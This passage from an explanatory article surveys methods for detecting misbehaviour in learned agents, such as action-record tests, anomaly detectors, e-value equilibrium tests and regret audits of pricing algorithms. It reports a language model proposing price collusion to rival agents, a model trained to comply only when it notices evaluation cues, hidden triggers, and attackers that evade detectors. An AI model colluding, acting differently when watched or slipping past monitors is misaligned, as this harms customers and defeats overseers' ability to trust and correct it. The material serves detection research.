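# Detecting misbehaviour in the policies of learned agents that share an environment

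## What recorded actions leave unknown about an agent's policy

A learned agent is a program that chooses its actions by a rule shaped by training, rather than by instructions a programmer wrote in full. Such agents are commonly trained by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and comes to favour the actions that earned higher rewards. Companies use learned agents to set prices, trade and steer vehicles. Large language models (programs trained to continue text) also act as agents when they send messages and operate software on someone's behalf. Agents share an environment when each one's results depend on what the others do, as when two pricing programs compete for the same customers. People who run, regulate or trade with these agents would like to know whether one of them would cheat if it had the chance, but often their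 only evidence is what it has done so far.

An agent's policy is the rule by which it acts. *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019) calls this rule a "behaviour" and defines it as a function that assigns a probability to each available action after any history, where a history is everything the agent has observed and done so far. A record of the agent's actions covers only the histories that occurred, so it doesn't show what the agent would do after any other history.

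### Four kinds of misbehaviour

The simplest kind of misbehaviour is taking an action that an operator has forbidden. Anyone who knows the rule and sees the action needs no further evidence of the violation, so the hard cases are violations that a policy would commit only after histories it has not yet reached.

An agent defects when it takes a private gain at the expense of the cooperation others expect, and a single action rarely shows whether it is doing so. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents to collect apples on a grid where each could fire a beam at the other. Two hits temporarily removed the rival and left the apples to the shooter. The researchers measured defection by how often agents fired, because they considered cooperativeness a property of policies, not of elementary actions. Agents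 trained where apples were scarce learned to fire more.

Collusion is coordination by some agents for their own ends, against the interest of others or of the operator. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, treat it as cooperation where somebody wanted competition, and their case studies include pricing algorithms in the German petrol market. The evaluation company Andon Labs tests language models in a simulated vending business called Vending-Bench. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), the company reported in February 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common price levels to rival agents there and later noted that the coordination had worked. The coordination was visible in the agents' messages. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*,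 study secret collusion, in which the agents' transcripts do not show the coordination.

A hidden trigger is a rare input or sequence of events that switches a policy from normal to harmful behaviour. Someone may have planted it during training, or it may have arisen by accident. The agent can behave faultlessly until the trigger occurs.

### Two sellers and three policies

Suppose two sellers of the same good simultaneously set a price, High or Low, in every round. Each earns 3 if both choose High and 1 if both choose Low. If only one chooses Low, that seller earns 5 and the other earns 0. These payoffs satisfy the conditions that Leibo and colleagues give for a social dilemma. A seller earns more from joint High than from joint Low (3 against 1) or from choosing High against Low (3 against 0). Two rounds of joint High also earn a seller more than undercutting in one round and being undercut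 in the other (6 against 5). Each seller is still tempted to choose Low, both out of greed when the other chooses High (5 against 3) and out of fear that the other will choose Low (1 against 0). Between the sellers, High is cooperation and Low is defection. For their customers these labels are reversed, and a regulator might well call joint High collusion.

Policy A always plays High. Policy B plays High until the rival plays Low, then plays Low forever, a strategy game theorists call "grim trigger". Policy C plays High except when a certain signal appears, such as an unusual order code that occurs on average once in 10,000 rounds.

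| Situation | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival has always played High, no signal | High | High | High |
| Rival has played Low at least once, no signal | High | Low | High |
| Signal appears | High | same as without it | Low |

A and B leave identical records against a rival that always plays High, however long the game lasts. C leaves the same record over 1,000 rounds if the signal never appears, which has a probability of 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 90%.

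Over ten rounds, a rival that always plays Low earns 50 against A. Against B, it earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. It would earn 30 against B by always playing High. B's threat therefore gives the rival a reason to keep its price up, and as long as the threat works, nobody sees B carry it out.

### Why the record cannot separate them

The argument needs only the multiplication of probabilities. Write x₁, x₂, … for the actions of the seller under observation and h₁, h₂, … for the histories just before it takes them. Under a policy π, the probability of a record of T rounds is

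P(record | π) = π(x₁ | h₁) × π(x₂ | h₂) × … × π(x_T | h_T) × E

where E collects the probabilities of everything else in the record, namely the rival's prices and the signals, each given what came before. E depends on the rival and the market and is the same whichever policy the seller has.

If two policies give the same action probabilities after every history reached in a record, that record is equally likely under both. If they agree after every history that can arise against this rival, each possible record has the same probability under both. A test is a rule that flags some records and passes the rest, perhaps deciding borderline cases at random. Its chance of flagging a policy is the sum, over all records, of the record's probability under that policy times the chance that the test flags the record. This sum is the same for both policies, so the test flags them equally often, even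 if one is guilty and the other innocent. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, similarly concludes that if two hypotheses about a language model give identical distributions of safety test data, no decision rule based on the model's behaviour can tell them apart.

A longer record does not help. Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, prove this for the reverse case, in which the agent's policy is known and its environment is in doubt. If two candidate environments give the same probability to every history that the policy can generate, no amount of data changes the odds between them. By the same reasoning, an observer who starts out believing that one seller in five uses B and the rest use A should still believe it after a million rounds of joint High. Variety in the record is not enough by itself either. Murjani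 and Patel construct a small maze in which the agent passes through every state and still learns nothing about which of two models is true, because it never takes the one action on which they differ. A seller's record could likewise span every season and level of demand without revealing B's threat, if the rival never played Low.

A record can still rule out some policies. If the seller answers a rival's Low with Low in a round without a signal, it is not following A or C. Longer records also make C easier to distinguish from A. The total variation distance between their records is about 0.095 over 1,000 rounds and about 0.95 over 30,000. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions, and ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Here it equals the probability that the signal appears at least once, and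 it limits how much more often any test can flag C than A. Against the same always-High rival, the distance between the records of A and B is zero for any number of rounds.

Watching for longer helps to expose C only if the signal comes as often under observation as it does otherwise. *Norms at a Price* (2026) considers one policy that always complies and another that complies only when observed. It argues that the data needed to tell them apart cannot be obtained, because scoring an episode makes it an observed one. The paper also points out that training has the same limitation as testing. Two policies that behave alike on the training data receive the same value and the same updates, so training on those data cannot favour the honest one.

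Players, like outside observers, may not learn what others would do in situations that never arise. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) describes play in which everyone responds as well as possible to beliefs that are correct about what happens but may be wrong about what would happen otherwise. For example, two sellers might both keep their prices high, each wrongly believing that the other would punish undercutting. If they care enough about later rounds, neither undercuts, so neither sees evidence that its belief is wrong.

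Economists do infer strategies from human players' choices, but their statistical methods select from strategies the researcher has listed beforehand, and the list can determine the result. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019), in *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, asked people to state their strategies in a game of the High/Low type and found that such methods could recover them fairly well from round-by-round choices. Romero and Rosokha (2023), in *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe two very different estimates from the same set of choices. One team estimated that 55% of players used tit-for-tat, which copies the other's last move, while a later author estimated that 90% used a type of randomised strategy called semi-grim. In their own experiment, they had players write their strategies down. A standard estimate from the resulting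 play made semi-grim one of the most popular strategies, although no player had written it. Romero and Rosokha also note that someone who plays tit-for-tat cannot distinguish opponents who always cooperate from those who follow tit-for-tat or grim trigger, and they suggest adding a little randomness to one's own play to find out.

### What else an observer may have

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall and Chan, 2024) distinguishes between black-box, white-box and "outside-the-box" access to AI systems. With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs and sees outputs. With white-box access, the auditor also sees the weights (the numbers set by training) and the internal activations (the values the network computes on the way to an output). Outside-the-box access gives the auditor information about training and deployment. If we add plain records to these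 kinds of access, the approaches to detection divide roughly as follows.

- Records of past play are enough for tests that compare an agent's actions with an expected policy, and for calculations of regret, meaning how much more the agent would have earned with another choice while the others' recorded actions stay fixed. Reports from other agents draw on records too, since each agent holds a partial record of its own.
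- Queries, or a chance to play against the agent, allow an observer to force a deviation and watch the response, and they support much of the search for hidden triggers.
- Internals are the material for activation probes, small classifiers that predict a property such as deception from a model's activations, while a proof made in advance needs the weights or some other complete description of the policy.
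- The training history mostly supports the other methods; it can point a search for triggers towards suspicious data, for instance.

A single query would distinguish A from B, because they act differently in the round after the rival plays Low once. For a stated pair of finite models, Murjani and Patel's algorithm finds such a missing experiment or certifies that the existing policy could never produce it. An observer with no particular alternative in mind has a harder task, because there are far more histories than anyone can try.

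Researchers also disagree about how much a system's answers to queries reveal about its policy. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, partly because an AI system is easy to query repeatedly and its answers are sure to match what it would do in practice. Santos-Grueiro denies that behaviour under test must match behaviour in practice, because a policy may depend on clues that it is being evaluated. To show that such a policy can exist, he trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply whenever the input contained an explicit sign of evaluation. It complied perfectly when those signs were present but departed from compliance in contexts that had the same meaning and lacked them. Because he trained the model to do this, the result does not show how often such policies arise without deliberate training. It does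 show that a system's answers are sure to match its behaviour in deployment only when the inputs are identical, which excludes tests whose inputs are recognisably different.

### Measuring how good a detector is

Most detectors give each case a score, and the observer flags the cases above a threshold. The false alarm rate, or type-I error rate, is the share of innocent cases flagged. Recall, or power, is the share of guilty cases flagged at a stated false alarm rate. Rose and colleagues cite the Neyman–Pearson lemma, by which no test has more power at a given false alarm rate than one based on the likelihood ratio, provided the innocent and guilty hypotheses are both fully specified. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the data under guilt divided by their probability under innocence. For A and B against the ever-High rival, that ratio is 1 for every possible record, so even the best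 test does no better than chance.

Suppose a detector gives four guilty sellers scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five innocent sellers scores of 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. At a threshold of 0.75, it flags two guilty sellers and no innocent ones, so its recall is 50% and its false alarm rate is zero. Lowering the threshold to 0.55 raises recall to 75%, but the detector then also flags one innocent seller, which raises the false alarm rate to 20%.

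The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random guilty case above a random innocent one, with ties counting as half; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The nine sellers form 20 guilty–innocent pairs, and the guilty seller has the higher score in 16 of them, so the AUROC is 0.80. No detector that uses only the record can exceed 0.5 when distinguishing B from A. When distinguishing C from A over 1,000 rounds, a detector that flags any Low has no false alarms, a recall of about 9.5% and an AUROC of about 0.55.

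Detectors with the same AUROC can differ in ways that matter in practice. Another detector might give one innocent seller the highest score and rank all four guilty sellers above the other four innocent ones. It would also rank the guilty seller higher in 16 of the 20 pairs, for an AUROC of 0.80. But an operator who can tolerate no false alarms would catch half of the guilty sellers with the original detector and none with this one.

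## Testing recorded actions against an expected policy

A record of an agent's actions is much stronger evidence when an observer can compare it with an expected policy. This may be the policy the agent is supposed to follow, a prediction learned from its earlier behaviour, or a game-theoretic prediction of how self-interested agents would play. A statistical test then measures how far the recorded actions depart from the expected policy and raises an alarm when chance is an unlikely explanation.

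Tests of recorded actions are often practical because many markets and games already log actions. The observer needs neither the agent's weights nor its owner's cooperation, and can apply the same test to a neural network, a hand-written program or a person. The observer can also use statistical theory to set a false alarm rate before seeing any data.

Supporters of this view can also answer the objection that a record omits unreached histories by arguing that an agent does harm only through its actions, and each action enters the record as soon as the agent takes it. If a monitor runs continuously and reacts within a few rounds, the observer may not need to know in advance what policy C (the seller that undercuts after a rare signal) would do. This answer works well where a single bad action does little damage and the observer can step in before the next one. It is weak for a trading program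 that could ruin a fund with one order. It also doesn't help with policy B's threat, which the seller may never have to carry out.

### Checking a supposed policy

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy consider an observer with a specific hypothesis about another agent's policy. The hypothesis gives a probability for each action after each history, so the probabilities usually change from round to round. The observer therefore cannot test the hypothesis by counting the actions and comparing the totals with one fixed distribution, as one would to check whether a die is fair.

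Their test instead scores how well the actions fit the changing probabilities. One score divides the probability of the action taken in each round by that of the most likely action, then averages these ratios. The table applies it to a five-round example from their paper, in which the agent can choose from three actions.

| Round | Supposed probabilities of actions 1, 2 and 3 | Action taken | Ratio |
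|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 2 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 3 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.0, 0.4, 0.6 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 2 | 0.50 |

The average ratio is 0.47, whereas an agent that followed the hypothesis would average about 0.81 over these rounds. But a faithful agent can also make a run of unlikely choices, and five rounds are few. The observer estimates how much chance could explain by simulation:

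1. In each round, the observer draws an imitation action from the supposed probabilities, given the history that actually occurred. These draws build up an imitation record.
2. The observer subtracts the imitation record's score from the real record's score at every stage of the interaction, and averages the differences. This average is the test statistic.
3. The observer draws a further set of imitation records, 50 in most of the experiments, and compares each with the first imitation in the same way. The results show what differences arise when the hypothesis is true.
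4. The observer fits a skew-normal curve to these results. This is a bell curve that can lean to one side, as the differences often do early in an interaction.
5. The p-value is the height of the curve at the real difference, divided by its height at the peak. The observer rejects the hypothesis if the p-value is below a chosen level, which was 0.01 in the experiments.

With three scores, 20 possible actions and 100 imitation records, each round of the procedure took less than 10 milliseconds on an ordinary desktop processor.

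Albrecht and Ramamoorthy first tried the test on agents that chose actions from a new random distribution each round and ignored other agents' actions. They simulated 1,000 interactions of 10,000 rounds each, giving the observer the right hypothesis in half and a wrong one in the rest. With most combinations of scores, the test made the right decision in nearly every round. A score based only on how often the agent took each action did very badly when the hypothesis was wrong. Over many rounds, all these random agents used each action about equally often, so their totals looked alike even though different agents had different action probabilities in any particular round.

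The results were more mixed for agents that reacted to the other player. In 78 two-player games, the test was generally accurate when the hypothesis was right but often failed to reject a wrong one. Changing the scores made no difference. The researchers traced the failures to parts of the policy that the interaction never reached. In a decision tree that branches on the other player's past moves, for example, an observer sees only the branches that those moves select. Accuracy improved markedly for decision trees when the other player moved at random and so reached more branches. It stayed relatively low for neural networks, some of which differed only slightly in probability from the hypothesis.

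The error rate is also less exact than the 0.01 level suggests. This test uses a ratio of heights on a curve, whereas a conventional p-value is the area under the curve's tails. On an exactly normal curve, the ratio falls below 0.01 at about three standard deviations from the peak. Chance produces differences that large only about 0.24% of the time, so a single check is stricter than its stated level. But the observer repeats the check as the record grows, and each check is another opportunity for a false alarm. The reported accuracy is the average share of rounds with a correct decision, which does not show how many faithful agents the test would have rejected at least once.

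### Learning what teammates normally do

Often nobody can write down the expected policy, because it is a trained neural network and each teammate sees only part of its input. In *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2023) consider a cooperative team in which an attacker takes over one agent after training, and they have the teammates learn what to expect.

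Once the team has finished learning its task, the researchers hold its policies fixed and run the team for 20,000 more episodes. During these episodes, each agent trains a separate predictor for every teammate. The predictor is a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory of earlier inputs, and it estimates the probabilities of the teammate's next action from the observing agent's own observations. When the team is in use, the observing agent computes for each action

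z = log(probability of the action taken / probability of the most likely action).

The score is zero when the teammate takes the action with the highest predicted probability, and negative otherwise. An action with a predicted probability of 0.1, when the most likely action had 0.6, scores about −1.8. The observing agent averages these scores over a window of recent steps and flags the teammate if this average, the "normality score", falls below a threshold. The ratio inside the logarithm, the action's probability divided by the highest probability, is the same one that Albrecht and Ramamoorthy average. Because of this division, an unlikely action lowers the score more when the prediction was confident.

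The researchers tested the detector in four settings: two battles in the video game StarCraft II, with teams of five and ten units; a task in which three agents chase a prey; and a foraging task in which five agents collect food on a grid. When the attacker chose the victim's actions to minimise the team's reward, the detector's AUROC was 1.00 in both battles and 0.98 in the other two settings. When the attacker distorted what the victim observed, the AUROC ranged from 0.87 in foraging to above 0.99 in the battles. In the ten-unit battle, which could last 150 steps, the detector caught both attacks in fewer than ten steps on average, with a false alarm rate close to zero.

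The researchers then trained an attacker to do as much damage as possible while staying unnoticed by the detector. In the battles and the chase, the attacker had to do less damage to avoid detection. In foraging, however, the detector caught one attack only about 20% of the time, even though it did as much damage as an attack that ignored the detector. The researchers suggest that the agents' observations may have too little in common for one to predict another, or that the task may need such exact coordination that a small departure ruins it.

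Robots often choose actions from a continuous range, such as the force each motor applies, instead of a short list. Splitting each range into a few levels quickly becomes impractical, since an action with nine dimensions and three levels in each would require a predictor with nearly 20,000 outputs. In *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025) instead predict a multivariate normal distribution. For nine dimensions, this takes 54 numbers, which describe the expected action and how its components vary together.

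The score is still the logarithm of a ratio, now between the predicted density at the action taken and the density at its peak. If the action has d dimensions and the prediction is right, the score has a mean of −d/2 and a variance of d/2 in every situation. This allows the observing agent to look for a shift in the mean with a standard method called CUSUM (cumulative sum). For unusually low scores, it keeps the running total

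cₜ = max(0, cₜ₋₁ + (m − zₜ)/σ − w),

where m and σ are the expected mean and standard deviation of the score and w is an allowance for ordinary variation. With four dimensions, m is −2 and σ is about 1.41, so with an allowance of 0.5 a score of −6 adds about 2.3 to the total. The agent raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. It keeps a similar total for unusually high scores, because a teammate that always takes the most expected action is also behaving abnormally.

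The table shows results for this detector in four simulated tasks. Each cell gives the AUROC, followed in brackets by the team's average reward under the attack.

| Behaviour of one agent | Multiwalker | Tag | World Comm | Pistonball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | (−12.7) | (101.8) | (37.6) | (228.6) |
| Minimises team reward | 0.996 (−107.6) | 0.993 (64.9) | 0.995 (26.7) | 0.999 (83.1) |
| Acts at random | 0.995 (−75.6) | 0.843 (68.1) | 0.677 (30.4) | 0.997 (202.1) |
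| Shifts each action slightly | 0.674 (−42.7) | 0.653 (90.4) | 0.884 (34.7) | 0.581 (215.1) |
| Trained to stay unnoticed, version 1 | 0.929 (−96.9) | 0.988 (65.1) | 0.992 (27.8) | 0.907 (95.5) |
| Trained to stay unnoticed, version 2 | 0.954 (−89.6) | 0.968 (69.2) | 0.912 (30.1) | 0.876 (139.3) |

Kazari and colleagues conclude that only attacks with very limited impact can escape detection, even partially. Their figures support this for the most damaging attacks but not for all the others. In World Comm, the team lost 7.2 points under random actions, about two-thirds of the loss under the most damaging attack, yet the AUROC was only 0.677. The team lost about the same, 7.5 points, under version 2 of the attacker trained to stay unnoticed, which was much easier to detect. In Multiwalker, the team lost 30 points under small shifts to each action, and the AUROC was 0.674. An operator would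 need to know how much loss is acceptable in the task before calling such attacks harmless.

Both detectors also depend on the team being trustworthy while the predictors learn. They compare an agent with its own earlier behaviour, so they detect changes of policy. If two agents were already colluding during that period, the predictors would learn collusion as normal behaviour, and the detectors might flag a teammate that stopped colluding.

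### Betting against equilibrium

When an observer repeatedly applies a test designed for a record of fixed length, each check adds another chance of a false alarm. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, avoid this problem and don't need an expected policy for each agent. They test whether the agents' play is consistent with a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could expect a higher reward if it alone changed its action.

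The test assumes payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For each agent and each action it might have taken instead, the observer computes in every round

X = payoff received − payoff of the alternative action,

holding the other agents' actions fixed. A negative X means that the alternative would have paid more. The observer then computes the e-value

E = 1 − λX,

where λ is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. An e-value is a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. Here the hypothesis is equilibrium, under which the expected value of X is zero or more, so the expected value of 1 − λX is at most 1.

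Gauthier and colleagues explain the e-value as the result of a bet. A gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets against equilibrium in every round, and λ controls how aggressively. Each round multiplies the gambler's wealth by that round's e-value, so after t rounds it is the running product

M = (1 − λX₁) × (1 − λX₂) × … × (1 − λXₜ).

In equilibrium, the gambler cannot expect to make money. By a result known as Ville's inequality, the chance that the product ever reaches some level b is then at most 1/b, however long the game lasts. The observer keeps one product for each action of each agent and raises an alarm when any of them reaches

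b = total number of actions of all agents / α.

This keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below α, even if the observer checks after every round and stops at will.

In the High/Low pricing game, dividing the payoffs by 5 puts them on the required scale. A seller that chooses High against High receives 0.6 and would have received 1 from Low, so X = −0.4. With λ = 1, each round in which both choose High multiplies the product for Low by 1.4. Two sellers with two actions each have four actions, so with α = 0.05 the threshold is 4/0.05 = 80. The product is about 79.4 after 13 rounds and 111.1 after 14, so the alarm comes in round 14. If both sellers chose Low, X for switching to High would be 0.2, and the product for High would shrink by a fifth each round.

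The alarm comes in round 14 whether the seller follows policy A (always High) or policy B (High until the rival plays Low), because both policies leave the same record here. The test shows that the sellers are not playing a single-round equilibrium, since each could have earned more by undercutting. A regulator worried about high prices might find that useful, and audits of sellers also use this gap between actual and possible earnings, which is a form of regret. But the alarm doesn't show whether a threat keeps the prices up.

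λ = 1 suits this example because every round points the same way. In a game where an action can beat the alternative by the full range of payoffs, X can equal 1, and a single such round would reduce the product to zero permanently. Gauthier and colleagues show that the gambler's wealth grows fastest in the worst case when λ equals η, the smallest average gain from switching that the observer wants to detect. The observer rarely knows η and so averages the products over all values of λ between 0 and 1. On the High/High record, this average passes 80 in round 19, five rounds later than with λ = 1.

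They also prove that the expected detection time with this average is at most

12 × [log b + log(4/η) + log(3/2)] / η²

rounds, using natural logarithms. For η = 0.4 and b = 80, the bound is about 532 rounds. It is so far above 19 because it also covers games in which payoffs vary widely by chance. A gain of 0.04 raises it to about 70,000 rounds. An agent that takes a small private gain in each round can therefore go undetected for a long time, and if the market changes in the meantime, the observer may never gather a usable record.

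In a simulation of 300 games played at equilibrium, each lasting 4,000 rounds, the test raised three false alarms. This 1% rate is well below the 20% that the researchers allowed, partly because they used a cautious λ of 0.05. The threshold grows with the number of actions in the game, which delays alarms in large games. Gauthier and colleagues therefore also offer a version that limits the expected share of alarms that are false, instead of the chance of any false alarm. It never raises its first alarm later than the stricter version.

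These guarantees assume that the agents' joint actions in each round are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Many policies of interest break this assumption. For example, B's next price depends on its rival's past prices. The limit on false alarms would still hold under some dependence between rounds if no alternative action had a higher expected payoff in the current round after any history. But cooperation in repeated games often breaks this condition, because it requires agents to pass up an immediate gain for the sake of later rounds.

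If two sellers both follow B and each values next round's earnings at least half as much as this round's, neither gains by undercutting. A seller that undercuts earns 5 once and then 1 per round, while joint High earns it 3 every round. Joint High is therefore an equilibrium of the repeated game, yet the test rejects equilibrium in round 14. The test raises the same alarm for two sellers that both follow A, whose policies are not an equilibrium of the repeated game because either could undercut the other forever without punishment.

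The observer also needs to know what reward each alternative action would have earned. For sellers, this requires a model of how many customers a lower price would have attracted, and an error in that model could cause a false alarm or hide a real deviation.

### Comparing play with a target policy

Agents often change the state of their environment by acting, as when a car moves into another lane. Game theorists call this a stochastic game. Checking for equilibrium in such a game would require the payoffs of entire sequences of events that never happened, so Gauthier and colleagues instead test whether agents follow a specified target policy. In each round, the observer divides the probability of the agent's action under an alternative policy by the probability of that action under the target policy. These ratios are also e-values, so the observer multiplies them as before. The threshold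 is now the number of agents divided by α.

The observer doesn't need to know the agents' payoffs, but does need an expected policy to compare their actions against. The operator of a trading program can supply one if it has written risk rules detailed enough to give each action a probability. A regulator examining a firm's pricing program usually has no such policy. It would first have to decide how an innocent seller sets prices, which may be the point in dispute.

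How fast the evidence grows depends on which states the agents visit. In each state, the logarithm of the ratio, averaged under the alternative policy, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two policies differ there. Gauthier and colleagues weight these divergences by how often each state occurs, and their bound on the detection time is inversely proportional to the total. A state that occurs once in 10,000 rounds therefore adds very little to the total, even if the policies differ greatly there.

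If the state includes whether the rival has ever played Low, this test can compare policies A and B. But against a rival that always plays High, the product never changes, so the test never raises an alarm.

When the policies differ in states that occur, the test behaves as the theory predicts. The researchers trained agents to play a simple form of soccer on a grid and mixed a more timid policy into the attacker's play. Detection time was inversely proportional to the square of the share of timid play, so halving that share made detection take about four times as long. The same relation held in a predator–prey game in which the observer did not know the size of the deviation and averaged over several possible sizes.

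However, these results concern agents that deviate from the start. An agent that behaves well at first and then changes can take much longer to detect, because its good behaviour lowers the product. Suppose the target policy chooses Low in 10% of rounds and the alternative chooses it in 50%. After 90 Highs and 10 Lows, the product is about 10⁻¹⁶. If a seller in a two-seller market then starts choosing Low half the time, the product takes about 79 more rounds on average to reach the threshold of 40, compared with about seven if the seller had done so from the first round.

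The CUSUM method in Kazari and colleagues' later detector largely avoids this delay because its total never falls below zero, so past good behaviour can't build up a negative total that offsets later misbehaviour. However, the method loses the guarantee over unlimited time. The total keeps returning to zero and can climb towards the threshold again each time, so over a long enough run even an honest agent will probably set off an alarm.

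### Messages as part of the record

For agents built on language models, the record may include the messages they exchange, and two colluding agents could hide a code in them. Tailor's *Audit the Whisper* (2025) combines text-based tests over repeated runs to look for such collusion. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (2026) proposes replaying logged prompts with a message reworded but its meaning kept, then comparing how the suspected partner and an outsider respond. If the partner's replies change more than the outsider's, this suggests that the original wording carried something only the partner understood.

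Replaying a prompt requires access to the agent, so this test loses part of the appeal of working from records alone. The reported trial was also small, with one environment, one model and ten markets per condition. The researchers scripted the speaker and instructed its partner to follow a code that rewording would destroy. The same language model reworded the messages and judged whether the rewording kept their meaning. Its validation score as a judge was 0.81, just above the required minimum of 0.80.

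The test would miss a code that uses the choice of topic, since a faithful rewording keeps the topic. It could also miss a convention that a model acquired in training. The outsider in the trial ran on the same model as the partner, so it might also respond to the convention, which would shrink the difference between their replies.

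## Measuring what an agent gave up by its choices

A regulator rarely has an expected policy to compare a firm's pricing program against, but it may not need one. It can check whether each price was a good reply to what rivals and customers were doing at the time. A seller that keeps passing up extra profit is either bad at setting prices or holding back for some other reason. The amount it passed up is its regret, which an auditor can measure without knowing the seller's policy or intentions.

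*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) turns this idea into an audit of pricing algorithms. Courts in the United States generally require evidence of an express agreement before they find collusion, partly because they cannot know what sellers were thinking. The audit follows the same principle, and a seller passes if its prices make sense for some plausible cost and some plausible information about the market.

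The researchers prefer records of real sales to other ways of examining an algorithm. Experts need a lot of time to read source code, and a neural network's code reveals little about its behaviour. Tests on simulated inputs cover only a small part of the situations the algorithm may face in the market. A firm could also hide collusion during these tests, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' true emissions from regulators.

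### Regret for each price charged

In round t, a seller with unit cost c charges a price pₜ and earns

uₜ(pₜ) = (pₜ − c) × xₜ(pₜ),

where xₜ(p) is the quantity it would sell at price p, given the prices its rivals actually charged. Hartline and colleagues measure the seller's calibrated regret, which other researchers call swap regret or internal regret. Over T rounds it is

R = max over σ of (1/T) × Σ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)],

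where σ is any rule that replaces each price with another, such as "charge 0.60 whenever you charged 0.66". To calculate it, the auditor sorts the rounds by the price charged, finds the best single replacement for each group of rounds, adds up the gains and divides by T. A seller that is still learning will make mistakes, so the standard is that its calibrated regret should shrink towards zero as the rounds accumulate.

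In the High/Low game, a seller that always plays High against an always-High rival earns 3 a round and would have earned 5 by playing Low. Its calibrated regret is therefore 2 a round.

A simpler measure, external regret (also called best-in-hindsight regret), compares the seller's earnings with what it would have earned by charging the best single price in every round. Hartline and colleagues show how a colluding seller could pass an audit based on this measure. In their example, two sellers have unit costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and each buyer's valuations of the two goods are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. Seller 2 instead charges 0.66. Seller 1 can recognise buyers who value both goods at 0.5 or less, and it charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66.

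Seller 1 earns an average of 0.178 per buyer from this plan. The best single price, about 0.52, would earn 0.177, so the seller has no external regret. But among only the buyers who faced 0.66, seller 1 would have earned 0.013 more per buyer by charging 0.60, and 0.019 more by charging 0.52. The extra profit from recognising poorer buyers hides the collusion in the overall total, but the separate totals for each price still show it.

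Sellers can also have low calibrated regret when their prices move together for innocent reasons. Hotels in a business district, for example, all charge more on weekdays because they know demand is higher then, and each price can still be the best reply to that day's demand. If every seller's calibrated regret falls to zero, their play approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which prices may move together but no seller that knows its own price could expect to gain by changing it.

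*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025), a follow-up, gives another reason to prefer the stricter measure. In its example market, neither seller has private information, and one uses a common type of learning algorithm that rarely chooses a price whose past profits are well below another's. The other seller can get this algorithm to charge high prices in a substantial share of the rounds. Both sellers then earn more than in any correlated equilibrium, yet both sellers' external regret vanishes.

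### Unknown costs and missing sales

Because the regulator may not know a seller's cost, Hartline and colleagues propose that it set a range of possible costs, calculate the calibrated regret at each one and take the lowest result, which they call the plausible regret. If the seller's true cost lies in the range, its plausible regret cannot exceed its true regret, so taking the lowest result favours the seller.

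The regulator also needs to know how much the seller would have sold at prices it did not charge. The e-value test of Gauthier and colleagues needs these figures from an outside source, but this audit estimates them from the seller's random price changes. In each round the seller logs the probability it gave to each price, the price it drew and the quantity it sold. If it drew price p with probability π(p), the auditor estimates sales at p as the quantity sold divided by π(p), and sales at every other price as zero for that round.

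Suppose a seller charges 0.60 in 95% of rounds and 0.50 in the other 5%, and sells 0.44 units on average at 0.50. For each round at 0.50, the auditor divides the units sold by 0.05, which gives about 8.8 on average, and records zero for every other round. The average over all rounds is 0.05 × 8.8 = 0.44, which matches the seller's average sales at 0.50. This method is called propensity scoring.

Estimates for rarely used prices are noisy, because a few large numbers have to balance many zeros. The auditor therefore adds an error margin to the estimated plausible regret and passes the seller only if the total is at most 2r, where r is the target level of regret. If every price has a probability of at least π in every round, the margin is at most

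δ = k × P × (1/π + 1) × √(2 ln(2k²/α) / T),

where k is the number of possible prices, P is the highest of them and α is the allowed chance of error. A seller that experiments too little has a large margin and fails. The researchers place this burden on sellers deliberately, and show that a seller can add the necessary experiments to any reasonably robust algorithm by occasionally choosing a price at random. But random prices cost money and add to regret themselves. A seller with 19 prices that gives each a probability of at least 0.1% would make 1.9% of its choices at random.

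### Pessimistic regret

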